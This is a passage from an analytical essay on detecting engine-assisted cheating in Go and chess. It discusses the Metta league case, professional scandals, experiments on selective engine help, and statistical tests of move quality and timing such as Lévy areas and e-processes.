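In the same exchange, Bill Spight argued that Metta had made far fewer than 50 real decisions. Some of the 50 moves were obvious replies to threats, and others belonged to sequences that a player would almost certainly finish once he started them. Spight counted about 12 independent choices and asked whether 11 matches out of 12 would seem as damning as 49 out of 50.

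If each of those 12 choices had an 80% chance of a match, an honest player would match at least 11 of them about 27% of the time. But the 80% comes from stretches of play that included forced moves, so the rate for free choices must be lower, and the 27% figure overstates Spight's point. At a 60% match rate, the chance falls to about 2%. Forced sequences help Metta's case only if this game had more of them than the comparison games, and Egeberg doesn't mention counting them when he describes his method.

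John Fairbairn, another contributor, gave two examples of how predictable Go moves can be. He looked at 100 moves of a game between a professional and an engine and found that 64 were next to the opponent's last move or within one space of it. He also recalled an event in London where experienced amateurs tried to guess every move of a professional game they had never seen. Scores of 60–70% were common, although players could ask for hints in return for a lower score.

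Players also questioned the range of moves analysed, 50 to 150 of a 166-move game. One contributor asked whether the league had chosen the range in advance, since choosing it afterwards could inflate the match rate. Leaving out the opening is normal, but in this game the opening favoured Metta's defence. A player called bernds found that Metta had invaded a corner in a way Leela did not suggest, and that Leela's estimate of Metta's chances fell steadily from move 16, a decline that someone using an engine would have had little reason to accept.

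### Leela as the standard of comparison

The analysts used Leela 0.11, which was not superhuman. Uberdude put its strength at about 5 or 6 dan, close to that of the players in the league. Regan and Haworth had a similar problem when they judged elite chess players with Rybka 3.

Leela's neural network had learned from the games of strong humans, so its first suggestions tended to be moves that a good amateur would consider natural. Bartleby thought that a weaker engine should match people less often, because there are more mediocre moves than good ones, but this assumes that the engine's mistakes are unrelated to human ones. As Leela searched for longer, it moved away from the natural moves. At move 51 of the disputed game, its first choice was the move Metta played, but after a longer search it ranked another move higher. As in chess, the match rate depended on the length of the search,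 and nobody knew how long a cheat would have let Leela search.

Uberdude got a different result with a stronger engine, Leela Zero, which showed the lead changing several times. One of the moves by Metta that Leela Zero rated worst still counted as a match because it was Leela's third choice.

Uberdude also looked at whether the winner's chances rose steadily throughout the game, as they often do when an engine beats a human. They did in Metta's win over Bajenaru, but also in Uberdude's own league game against a 6- or 7-dan in January 2015, before Leela existed. An honest player had produced a pattern that might otherwise look suspicious, as in the old chess games that Barnes and Hernandez-Castro collected.

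### The appeal

The appeals commission reversed the decision on 18 May 2018. Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal* calls the suspicion understandable, given Metta's exceptional results, and accepts that the league manager acted in good faith. But the Italian team had exposed weaknesses in the analysis, and the commission did not consider cheating proven beyond reasonable doubt. It thought proving outside help in an internet game was "hard if not impossible" with the available tools, and it advised the European Go Federation to record players on camera.

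Because the league had to prove its accusation, the commission did not need to declare Metta innocent, and it did not do so. Reasonable doubt is a stricter standard than the comfortable satisfaction that FIDE requires in chess. The league's evidence would probably have failed FIDE's standard too, because nobody had measured how often honest players reached 98%. For the following season, Pandanet (2018) asked players to confirm that they would use no outside help and would accept the arbitration board's decisions.

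In June, after the appeal, Milos Bojanic reported in *Decision* (2018) that he had screened all 180 games in the division. Fewer than ten seemed suspiciously similar to Leela's play, and only a few, including two of Metta's, still did after a closer look. He then went through Metta's games move by move and gave more weight to unforced moves, especially those where a player leaves a local fight to play elsewhere. This was better than counting every move equally, and it resembles Regan's principle that a match on a hard choice is stronger evidence than a match on an obvious one.

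However, Bojanic had to decide for himself which moves were unforced, and one critic called two of them almost forced. Another player asked for the same detailed analysis of many other people's games. Bojanic instead pointed to his screening, which had also found a European professional with similarly few errors. Without that detailed comparison, it is hard to tell whether other players' choices would have looked as suspicious as Metta's.

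Ales Cieply reported that Metta found moves better than Leela's first choice almost three times as often in his regular games as in the league. That could mean he was following Leela online, but Cieply acknowledged that there were few such moves and the effect might disappear with more games. Using the move times in the game record, one analyst classed 80% of Metta's moves as fast and found that many were played too quickly for him to have entered the opponent's move into Leela and waited for an answer. This makes constant use of Leela less likely, although a cheat could look up a whole sequence and then play it quickly.

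### Counting points instead of matches

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen proposed measuring how good each move was, regardless of whether it matched the engine's. They start from the score mean, KataGo's estimate of the final margin in points. The effect of a move is the change it makes to that estimate:

effect = score mean after the move − score mean before the move

Both estimates are from the perspective of the player who moves. The effect is the Go counterpart of centipawn loss, except that mistakes count as negative, so an excellent move has an effect of about zero and a three-point mistake about −3.

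Points also measure mistakes better than winning probabilities do. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a one-point mistake that lowers the probability of winning by 5 percentage points early in the game but by 50 near the end. An analyst who averaged the changes in probability would give the late mistake ten times the weight of the early one, although each lost one point.

Like centipawn loss, the average effect depends on how difficult the positions are. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen therefore compare each move with KataGo's best option and with the average and median of the other moves KataGo evaluated. They also check whether the winner's chances rose almost continuously, and how he played once they passed about 98%. An engine that maximises its probability of winning gains nothing from a larger margin, so it may then give up points for safety.

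They applied this to four online games that a professional player had analysed:

- In game 1, White made almost no mistakes against a professional until move 86, when his chance of winning reached 98%. His play then became less precise. They thought he had probably used an engine.
- In game 2, the average effects were −0.25 and −0.20, in a game where weaker moves would have cost many points. They suspected both players.
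- In game 3, both averages settled at around −0.65 and the lead changed hands. They thought that neither player had used an engine.
- In game 4, Black had an average effect of −0.16 up to move 61 against another professional, and his play became less precise once he was winning. They suspected Black.

Black made 31 moves in that part of game 4, so he gave away about 5 points in total. At the rate of the players in game 3, he would have given away about 20. The difference is large, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the figure for game 3 covers the whole game, including later fights where mistakes may lose more points.

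The four games illustrate the method but don't validate it, because nobody confessed and the professional's suspicions came from the same moves that the metric measures. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen don't report how average effects are distributed among honest players of each rank, so an official cannot convert −0.16 into a z-score or estimate how often the method would accuse an innocent person.

The best evidence for the method is a single case from an online tournament, where the researchers used their tools to catch a player who then admitted cheating. They warn that a clever cheat could avoid some of the engine's first choices and add a few larger mistakes to escape detection. They also doubt that fully automatic detection will ever be feasible, because it risks false accusations.

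### Professional cases

Statistics have played little part in the best-documented professional cases. In January 2020 a player in South Korea's qualifying tournament for professionals secretly filmed the board with a small camera. An accomplice in a nearby internet café entered the moves into an AI program (Lee, *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment*), and the player received the answers through an earphone (Kwon, *How AI turned the ancient sport of Go upside down*). The court sentenced him to one year in prison with two years' probation.

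A confession settled the case of Kim Eun-ji, a 13-year-old South Korean professional ranked 2 dan. In September 2020 she shocked many people by beating Lee Yeong-ku, a national team member with the top professional rank of 9 dan, in an online tournament. Lee suggested she might have used AI, and she admitted it. The Korea Baduk Association suspended her for a year, as Park (2020) reports in *Go player cheated using AI*, and introduced penalties of up to a permanent ban for future offenders. The surprising result may have prompted the suspicion, but it would have been weak evidence without her admission, since weaker players sometimes win.

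In China, the deciding evidence against Qin Siyue, another professional 2-dan, was a phone that referees found during a routine check at the national team championship in December 2024. Video and witnesses confirmed that she had hidden it in the venue that morning and used an AI program during her game. The Chinese Weiqi Association banned her for eight years, according to Global Times' *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating* (2025).

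In December 2022, Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, in the semifinal of the Chunlan Cup, a major international tournament. Li's national teammate Yang Dingxin suggested on social media that Li had cheated. South Korean reports compared Li's play to an AI's, but Yang presented no clear evidence, as Ryu notes in *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?*. The Chinese Weiqi Association investigated and found no evidence of cheating. It banned Yang for six months from every competition except a final he had already reached, according to Global Times' *AI improving the game Go, while ‘ruining’ it at the same time* (2023). Shin told Kwon that he did not know whether Li had cheated.

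Yang had challenged Li to play 20 games in a room with all signals blocked and no toilet breaks, and had offered to retire if the public then thought he had wronged Li. The results alone would have been a weak test, because Li would win 10 games on average if he was as strong as Yang and about 7 if he was 100 Elo points weaker, with a standard deviation of a little over 2 games. The moves would have been more useful, because an analyst could have compared the points Li lost per move in the sealed room and in his tournament games.

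### Players who have learned from engines

Playing like an AI is not very suspicious when professionals train to do so. Shin told Kwon that he spends more than 70% of his training time with KataGo. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe current human play as a blend of human and AI styles. A null model based on games played before 2016 would therefore predict too few matches with AI moves for an honest player today, much as an outdated rating does for an improving teenager in chess.

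An early case arose in amateur Go in 2018, when the little-known Liu Chao beat Hu Yuqing, one of China's leading amateurs, with a phone in his shirt pocket and its camera facing the board. Other players suspected that he was following the program Leela Zero. Liu denied it but said that he had practised with the program, according to South China Morning Post's *Player who stunned ‘king of Go’ in Chinese tournament denies cheating*. He accepted that his tactics might resemble the program's, as CGTN's *Chinese Go player denies cheating allegations* reports. The organisers found no earpiece and had no right to examine the phone, so the case remained unresolved. Liu lost in the next round after officials had told him to move the phone, which is consistent with either cheating or an ordinary loss.

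Metta's defenders similarly argued that training could explain why he often chose the same moves as Leela, since he had reportedly studied with it for two years. But training should have had the same effect when he played in person, so Egeberg's comparison with those games was the strongest part of his case. Its weakness was that Egeberg used only one online game for the comparison. Metta's match rates in the two earlier league games were 86% and 78%, much closer to the 70–80% he had scored in person.

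Counting the points a player's moves lose avoids part of this difficulty, because it doesn't penalise him for playing in an engine's style. But a player who has memorised an engine's opening moves will lose almost no points while he repeats them, so an analyst still has to leave those moves out. If study has made him stronger throughout the game, the analyst also needs an up-to-date estimate of his strength.

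One player in the Metta thread proposed collecting better comparison data by having many people play serious games under observation, which would show how honest players who train with engines now perform. Spight suggested also asking some players to cheat on purpose and comparing those games with their honest games.

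## Experiments on how much a few engine moves help and whether people notice

David Smerdon, who later reviewed Kramnik's claims for FIDE, ran chess experiments much like the one Spight suggested for Go. He and Jordan von Hippel, a graduate student he advised at the University of Queensland, told some players to expect engine moves and then asked other people to spot them. They studied selective assistance, which means using the engine for only a few well-chosen moves. The researchers supplied the moves, so they knew who had received help.

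### A tournament with assigned cheats

Von Hippel's *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* describes a private online tournament for eight players rated between 1700 and 2300. Each played every other player twice, for 56 games in all, without knowing who the opponent was. Before a game, the researchers told some players that they would be cheating. During the game, the researchers sent those players Stockfish 10's first choice at moments the researchers judged critical, much as Feller's accomplices had done. The players could ignore the suggestions, and sometimes did to avoid looking suspicious.

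After the tournament, players could accuse any of their opponents of cheating. An accuser gained one point if the accusation was correct and lost one if it was false, and a correctly accused cheat lost 1.5 points. The researchers paid players for each point, so an accusation was worth making if the accuser was more than 50% sure. Cheats therefore had a strong reason to avoid suspicion. For example, if engine moves added 0.15 points per game, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of being accused would cancel the gain.

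Smerdon discussed the results in a podcast, *This Grandmaster Ran The World's Largest Chess Cheating Experiment* (2024). PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the complaints were correct. Smerdon compared this with 50% for chance, which is the right comparison only if half of the possible accusations were true. If players had cheated in 40% of cases, random complaints would have been correct 40% of the time. The 69% figure is also imprecise. With 50 complaints, for instance, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The figure also leaves out cheats whom nobody accused.

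The best predictor of a complaint was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not the opponent had cheated. Neither the number of engine moves the opponent played nor the rating gap made people more suspicious. Smerdon suspects that players were blaming others for their own bad play. Blunders also lose games, and people may be more suspicious when they lose. Either way, a platform that uses complaints to choose whom to investigate will partly be selecting people whose opponents blundered.

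Players who thought they had faced a cheat played worse in that game and for the rest of the tournament. Playing badly also seems to make players suspicious, which could explain the result within that game. The later games are better evidence that suspicion makes people play worse, although poor form throughout the tournament would produce the same pattern.

### Judging finished games

For the second experiment, Smerdon and von Hippel turned the games into an online survey. The 56 games gave 112 performances, one by White and one by Black in each game. The researchers selected 72, balancing those with and without cheating, and showed each participant seven. Participants saw the moves, the time spent on each, a graph of the engine's evaluation and approximate ratings for both players. They could also analyse the games with their own engine. Smerdon, writing as smurfo in *Can You Catch A Chess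 Cheater?*, offered cash prizes for the best scores.

On average, participants were right about 54% of the time. Stronger players did somewhat better, but years of chess experience mattered more. Even so, people with over ten years of experience were right only 58% of the time. Caruana got three out of seven right, but seven answers are far too few to judge anyone's ability.

With thousands of participants, an accuracy of 54% is clearly better than guessing, but the advantage is too small to be much use. If 1 in 100 online players cheat, and an experienced player is right 58% of the time about both cheats and honest players, that player's suspicion raises the probability that an opponent is cheating from 1% to about 1.4%. This weakens the argument by Arfa, the dissenting chair in Kramnik's case, that other top players' suspicions were reasonable grounds for Kramnik's own. Top players may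 do better when they know an opponent well or can look at many games, and Smerdon acknowledged that judging seven unrelated games is especially hard.

Tournament players complained only when they chose to, presumably when they felt surest, whereas survey participants had to give an answer for every game. The gap between 69% and 54% therefore does not show that people detect cheating better when they are playing.

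Accounts of the survey differ on the number of participants. Von Hippel reports over 10,000, *Chessable-supported Researchers at the Saint Louis Chess Conference* gives 6,769 from 140 countries, and PedroPinhata says more than 4,000 took the test and verified their rating. The larger numbers most likely include people who did not finish or did not verify a rating.

The prize list offers a rough check on the number of guessers. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 128 chance of getting all seven games right, so 10,000 guessers would produce about 78 perfect scores and 4,000 would produce about 31. There were 45. That fits the smaller count better, although a few games that fooled nearly everyone would also have reduced the number of perfect scores. These figures also mean that the prize-winners may simply have been lucky, which is another example of the look-elsewhere effect.

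Smerdon hoped to present the full analysis in September 2025, but in February 2026 the University of Queensland's list of his publications still had no paper on either experiment. The percentages therefore come from an interview. They do not separate missed cheats from false accusations, and false accusations matter far more to an innocent player.

### Players who did not expect cheating

In a smaller experiment in Spain, only one of the players whose opponents had engine help reported suspecting an opponent. Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez (2025), in *La percepción de ajedrecistas expertos sobre las trampas en ajedrez online*, paired 24 players rated between 2100 and 2500 for two online games each. In every pair, one player had no help and the other could consult an engine, either without limit or three times per game. The researchers told the unaided players nothing about engines.

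Some changed their minds in the interview afterwards, when the researchers asked whether the opponent might have had help. One became almost certain of it, saying it explained why brilliant moves had come between very ordinary ones. The players who had an engine themselves were more suspicious during the games, because they assumed their opponents might have one too.

Unaided players who thought they were playing badly tended not to suspect cheating. They blamed the result on their own poor form or the opponent's luck. Smerdon found the opposite, probably because his players knew some opponents were cheating and could earn money by identifying them. A blunder may lead to an accusation mainly when the player is already thinking about cheating.

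### The value of one well-timed move

None of these experiments had enough games to measure how much a few engine moves are worth. Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, solved this problem in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) by using engines for all the players. Keren had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1500, about the level of a solid club player. Stockfish at its maximum setting of 3190 could replace a limited number of White's moves. Keren averaged the results over a million games, so chance has almost no effect on them.

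The last column of the table uses the Elo formula to convert the scores into rating points gained.

| Help for White | Average score | Approximate gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 0 |
| One random move | 0.512 | None |
| Five random moves | 0.585 | 50 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 | 140 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 | 255 |

A single well-timed move helped far more than five random ones. The gain of 140 points is close to Anand's estimate of 150 for one yes-or-no answer per game, but that may be a coincidence, since Anand was thinking of much stronger players and a different kind of help.

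Each further move adds less. In a January 2026 version of the study, which reported slightly lower scores, one, two, three and four well-timed moves gave scores of 0.67, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.91. Four moves are a tenth of a forty-move game, which is below the threshold of a fifth to a third of the moves that *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) gives for detection from move quality.

With one engine move at a random point in the game, the average score was 0.003 lower than with no help. If both averages come from a million games, the difference is too large to be chance. Perhaps a strong move sometimes starts a plan that a 1500-rated player cannot continue.

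### Why timing matters

Before each of White's moves, Keren's simplest timing rule roughly estimates how much help would raise White's expected score. It takes the expected score after the helper's move and subtracts the expected score after the kind of move a 1500-rated player would choose. Keren averages ten simulated moves for each expected score and adjusts the engine's evaluations to fit how games ended.

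The helper steps in when the difference reaches a threshold. With one move available, the best threshold was 0.205, so the helper waited until White was about to lose roughly a fifth of a point. This rule alone gave a score of 0.656.

Most positions offer nothing like that. Often the weaker player would find a good enough move anyway, or the game is already so one-sided that a better move hardly changes the result. A randomly chosen move usually falls in one of these positions.

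The helper also has to decide without knowing what will happen later. If it acts on the first sizeable mistake, it cannot correct a bigger one later, but if it waits too long, the game may end with the help unused. A helper with three moves can be less selective at first, and its best thresholds were 0.133 for the first move, 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the third.

A more elaborate rule predicts from the game so far how large White's remaining mistakes will be, and uses an engine move when that looks at least as valuable as saving it. To measure how much better timing could help, Keren played some games both ways, using the help immediately or saving it for the next suitable moment, and counted the better result. This raised the average by only 0.018, so the rule rarely missed a much better opportunity.

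### Whether people would gain as much

Keren expects people to gain less than engines because they more often waste a good position. He compared human games with engine games in which White had reached a similar advantage at the same point, and found that the humans scored about 0.08 lower on average. Subtracting this from the engines' 0.705 with one well-timed move gives about 0.63 for a human with the same help. That is a gain of about 80 rating points over the engines' 0.515 without help.

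That correction leaves out other differences. Keren's helper can simulate White's likely mistakes using the same engine at the same setting, while a human accomplice has to guess what the player would miss. Stockfish plays at 1500 partly by adding randomness to its choice of moves, so its mistakes may be easier to exploit than a person's. Grandmasters make far fewer mistakes that lose a fifth of a point, so one move would probably help them less.

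In Keren's games, White plays its unaided moves at full strength, but the cheats in Smerdon's tournament played worse on their own moves. Smerdon said they were distracted and felt a bit guilty. The engine moves improved the quality of their games, but their weaker play cancelled some of that benefit. Smerdon therefore doubts that a few suggestions per game would add many rating points. If Keren's estimate for humans is right, a cheat whose own play fell by 80 points would gain nothing.

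The weaker unaided moves would also partly hide the cheating from a test based on average move quality. But a suspicious opponent may play worse too, which would increase the cheat's gain. Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez likewise found in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)* that suspicion alone hurt players' performance.

The Spanish players' impressions support Smerdon's doubts. Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García report in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)* that players with unlimited help won every game but one, which was drawn, while those with three consultations found them useful but did not feel they had a sizable advantage. This second group often found the engine's evaluation more useful than its suggested move, which could be confusing without the follow-up moves. One player misheard a suggestion and played the wrong move despite his doubts about it.

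These impressions come from an experiment of only 24 games, so they cannot rule out a gain as large as Keren's. The players also said they would use the help much better after 200 or 300 games, and Smerdon similarly allowed that cheats might improve with practice. An experienced cheat could therefore gain more than the volunteers in either experiment.

A direct test would need human players who had agreed to take part, with each game randomly assigned to one of three conditions:

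- The player expects no help and receives none.
- The player expects help and receives one move, timed by Keren's rule.
- The player expects help but never receives it.

Comparing the two conditions without engine moves would measure how much distraction worsens play, and comparing the two in which players expect help would measure how much the move itself helps. The researchers could also vary whether opponents knew that cheating was possible, to separate out the effect of suspicion.

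If one move really adds 0.11 points per game, each condition would need about 300 games for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Detecting a gain half that size would take about four times as many. Keren hopes to run a human experiment but says tuning the timing rules would require many games. Researchers could avoid some of that work by starting with the thresholds from his engine games. They could predict the player's unaided moves using Maia, a family of engines trained to choose the moves people of a given strength would play.

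## Testing when the good moves come, and how few assisted moves can be caught

An engine move helps most when the player would otherwise have gone wrong, but Regan's z-score does not depend on when the good moves come. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, the mathematician Christian Turk and the statistician Nicholas Polson propose a test of timing and use simulated games to estimate how many assisted moves are needed to trigger it.

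### What a total leaves out

Suppose a game has 20 easy positions, where an honest player has a 90% chance of matching the engine, and 20 hard ones, where he has a 30% chance. The expected total is 24 matches, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Two players could both reach 24 in different ways:

| Player | Matches in easy positions | Matches in hard positions | Total | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
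| Honest | 18 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Assisted | 14 | 10 | 24 | 0 |

The assisted player has hidden his help by playing worse where the moves were easy. If the two players made errors of the same sizes in different places, their average centipawn loss would also be equal.

Turk and Polson prove this in general. They keep the positions of a game fixed and reassign the player's matches and errors among them. This doesn't change the average loss, the match rate or Regan's z-score, because each is a sum that doesn't depend on order. They conclude that no aggregate statistic can detect a cheat who rearranges his good moves in this way.

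That conclusion is too broad, because an analyst can catch the assisted player in the table without knowing the order of his moves. Tested separately, his hard positions give a z-score of 1.95 and his easy ones −2.98. Regan's additional test, borrowed from Spiegelhalter, compares each probability with its own outcome. In these matches, it gives the assisted player a score of about 3.6 and the honest player zero. The total mainly leaves out which positions the player got right, and the order of the moves is only one way to recover some of that information.

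### A signed measure of what follows what

Turk and Polson describe a game as a path. At each of the player's turns, they record the move number, the difficulty of the position, the quality of the move and the running count of engine matches. They calculate a Lévy area for each pair of these quantities, which gives six areas per game. A Lévy area measures whether changes in one quantity tend to come before or after changes in the other.

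The important one pairs difficulty with quality. Leaving aside a small correction for the ends of the game, it is

area = ½ × Σ (previous difficulty × current quality − current difficulty × previous quality)

An example game has five turns, and only the third position is hard. That position has a difficulty of 1, and the others have a difficulty of 0. The player makes one especially good move, with a quality of 1, and the rest have a quality of 0.

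| When the good move comes | Area |
|---|---|
| Turn 2, just before the hard position | −½ |
| Turn 3, in the hard position | 0 |
| Turn 4, just after the hard position | +½ |

On a graph with difficulty on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical, the path of the game in the last row goes right, then up and to the left, then back to the start. It traces a triangle of area ½ anticlockwise. The path for the first row goes round the same triangle clockwise. The path for the middle row goes out and back along a single line, so it encloses no area.

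Turk and Polson assume that an honest player gets worse as soon as a position gets harder, so his path has no consistent direction and his area averages about zero. Real games support the assumption that difficulty lowers accuracy. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) examined more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that players chose the best move less often when the engine needed more computation to analyse the position. In slow games, doubling that computation lowered the chance of finding the best move by about two percentage points.

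For the cheat, Turk and Polson assume that good moves come one turn after difficult positions, which makes the area positive.

### Evidence as a bettor's fortune

A single game's areas are too noisy to prove anything, so the test accumulates evidence over many games. It first measures how far a game's six areas lie from the average of the player's honest games, allowing for their usual spread. It then calculates p, the approximate share of honest games at least that unusual, and converts it into a factor:

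factor = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

The factor works like a bet that the player is not honest, made by someone who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each game. A game in the middle of the honest range multiplies the money by 0.64. A game so unusual that only 1% of honest games would equal it multiplies the money by 4.45. If the player is honest, these bets lose slightly on average.

The bettor's running total is an e-process, a measure of evidence that officials can check after every game without raising the guaranteed limit on false alarms. The alarm goes off when the total reaches $100. If the player is honest, a bettor who plans to stop at $100 still ends with no more than $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. This is an example of Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states for any alarm level.

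Checking a z-score repeatedly offers no such protection. An honest player has a 1% chance of exceeding 2.33 on a single check. If an official recalculates the score after every game and acts the first time it passes 2.33, the chance of a false alarm rises toward 100% as more games are played.

Turk and Polson trace one simulated match by a heavily assisted player:

| Game | Share of honest games at least as unusual | Factor | Bettor's money |
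|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | $2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | $2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | $2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | $45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | $28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | $30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | $17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | $11.95 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | $9.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | $172.64 |

The money passes $100 at game 10. All of the growth comes from games 4 and 10, and the other eight together would have turned $1 into 55 cents. The formula gives the factor of 17.75 when a game is more unusual than all 800 honest games in the comparison set. This appears to be the largest factor possible with a set of that size. If so, no single game can set off the alarm by itself.

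### What a 1% limit means for a whole sport

The 1% limit applies to each player separately. Among 10,000 in-person players, of whom one might be a cheat, setting the alarm at $100 could lead to up to 100 false accusations.

The actual number of false alarms should be lower. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that a test with a guaranteed limit of 5% may, for example, raise a false alarm only 3.2% of the time. Because of this gap, officials who commit to a fixed number of games can sometimes lower the alarm level, but they may lose the guarantee if they keep monitoring beyond that number.

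In the main simulation, none of 400 honest matches set off the alarm. Turk and Polson calculate that an honest player's fortune would have to be about six standard deviations above its average to reach $100 at game 60. This understates the risk of a false alarm because it covers only the last game, when an honest player's fortune has usually shrunk to almost nothing. A false alarm is more likely earlier in the match. When they simulated 300 honest matches at Magnus Carlsen's level of accuracy, one (0.3%) set off the alarm. At that rate, there would still be about 33 false alarms for every in-person cheat.

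The 1% limit on the chance of a false accusation applies to each player separately, so the number of false accusations can increase as officials monitor more players. Turk and Polson's claim that officials can monitor any number of players without a correction holds only for the limit on each player. Averaging all the players' fortunes would preserve a 1% limit for the group, but an alarm would then show only that someone was probably cheating. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 10,000 players below 1%, officials could raise the alarm level to $1 million. At the growth rate in the simulation, the heaviest cheat would then take about 44 games to catch, compared with about 15 at $100.

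### How much help sets off the alarm

Each simulated game has 40 turns. The strength of the assistance ranges from 0, where quality falls with the difficulty of the current position, to 1, where it rises with the difficulty of the previous one. Random variation then affects every move. Turk and Polson ran 400 matches of up to 60 games at each strength:

| Strength of assistance | Chance that an assisted game looks more suspicious than an honest one | Power over 60 games | Median games to alarm |
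|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.008 | – |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.025 | – |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 27 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 14 |

Guessing would give 0.50 in the second column, so even the strongest assistance is hard to recognise in a single game. The power at 0.15 is below the 1% limit on false alarms, so the test is practically useless there.

A second simulation counts assisted moves. The cheat gets engine-quality moves on the turns just after the hardest positions and plays honestly otherwise. Over a match of 40 games, the power was:

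| Assisted moves per game of 40 | Power |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Almost none |
| 8 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1.00 |

In Keren's *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), one or two well-timed assisted moves brought large gains, so the most effective kind of cheating uses far too few for the test to catch.

Turk and Polson present the second set of results as a limit on any method that relies on move quality, but their own figures suggest that a different test could do better. At a strength of 0.50, the area between difficulty and quality averages 0.21, compared with −0.01 for honest games, and its standard deviation is about 0.40. The difference is 0.57 standard deviations for a single game, or 4.4 standard errors for an average over 60 games. A z-test on that average, used once at the end with a 1% false-alarm rate, would catch about 98% of these cheats instead of 46%.

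The simpler test is more powerful than Turk and Polson's score, partly because their score is designed to allow a check after every game. The rest of the difference arises because their score counts an unusual area in either direction, and in any of the six pairs, as equally suspicious. The simpler test depends on the assumption that cheating makes one particular area positive, which officials would first have to establish in real games.

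The simulated cheat also uses the engine in every game. The average logarithm of the factor is +0.313 in games with the strongest assistance and −0.295 in honest games. If the cheat took that much help in fewer than about 48% of his games, the bettor's money would tend to shrink, and an alarm would depend on several very unusual games close together. Officials could partly counter this by dividing the initial $1 among bettors who start at different times.

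### Uniform and selective cheats

Turk and Polson compare two kinds of cheating. A uniform cheat takes a little help on every move. A selective cheat has the same total accuracy as an honest player, but makes his best moves when they are most useful. The table shows how often each test ranks an assisted game as more suspicious than an honest one, with 0.50 again equal to guessing.

| Cheat | Test of totals | Test of timing | Both combined |
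|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.987 |
| Selective | 0.489 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

Turk and Polson sensibly recommend the combined test because it has little downside and protects against both kinds. They propose keeping Regan's model as the part that measures totals.

The exact numbers are less reliable. A score of 1.000 means that every uniform cheat's game looked more suspicious than every honest game. Near-perfect games from before computers show that totals separate real games much less well, so this simulated cheat must have had a lot of help. For the selective cheat, Turk and Polson elsewhere report 0.75 for the timing test instead of 0.949, without explaining the difference.

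The selective cheat's games were whole honest games with their moves rearranged. In the version with Carlsen's accuracy, the honest and rearranged games had the same average loss (4.27 centipawns), match rate (47%) and z-score (−1.05). The test of timing caught this cheat in 61% of 40-game matches. But rearranging a whole game can change the quality of nearly every move, so we can infer little from this result about how often the test would catch someone who takes three moves from a friend in the hall.

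A real cheat could not rearrange his moves so freely either. To keep his totals normal, he would have to make extra mistakes in easy positions, where an opponent could punish them and an arbiter might notice them.

### The delay between difficulty and accuracy

The simulation's most important assumption is that help arrives one turn late, but a player facing a hard position needs the engine's move for that position. In the five-turn example, a good move in the hard position gives an area of zero. A cheat who asked for help whenever he was stuck might therefore add nothing to the area that provides nearly all of the simulated signal.

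Li and Ferreira (2025), in *Follow the Leader*, report an earlier theorem about Lévy areas. Under its assumptions, the delay must be exactly one step for the sign of the area to reveal which of two series leads. Even a built-in delay may leave a weak signal. *Say, Echo, Do* (2026) uses a Lévy area to measure whether an institution's trades come before changes in the tone of the news about it. The area had the predicted relationship with later returns in 27 of 29 simulated markets, but the relationship was statistically significant in only nine.

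Another of Turk and Polson's six areas, which pairs difficulty with the running count of matches, might help because it grows when matches fall on hard positions, even without a delay. But in their main simulation, using the difficulty–quality area alone lowered the single-game score only from 0.624 to 0.619, so the other five areas added almost nothing. They also describe the rearranged good moves in one place as falling on the hardest positions and in another as coming just after them. Placing the good moves on the hardest positions would be a much better test, because people are likely to cheat that way.

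Honest players may also produce the delay that the test treats as suspicious. A player who thinks for 20 minutes and finds the right plan in a hard position may play the next few moves accurately because he has already worked them out. A comparison set of his real games would include this habit. But Turk and Polson also suggest generating the comparison games from Regan's model, which chooses every move independently. Those games would contain no plans, so an honest player who followed a plan could look like a cheat.

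The time spent on each move might provide a better signal. Turk and Polson mention clock readings as part of a game's record, but their simulated games contain only move numbers. In the slow games that Sunde and colleagues studied, the chance of playing the best move fell by 2.3 percentage points with each extra minute spent on it, probably because players think longest when they are unsure. Someone who waits for an engine's answer in hard positions could show the opposite pattern, with their slowest moves among their best.

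### When an honest player's games change

The 1% guarantee also depends on the bets staying fair throughout a match. Turk and Polson multiply the factors as if games were independent, and acknowledge that fatigue and momentum could make this assumption wrong.

Evidence on momentum is mixed. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) reports longer winning and losing streaks in 123 million Lichess games than in the same results after shuffling. Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis*, accounted for the rating difference in each game and found little evidence that recent results consistently affected the next one, although some players did show an effect. Neither study measured whether good moves followed hard positions, so they can't settle whether Turk and Polson's factors are independent.

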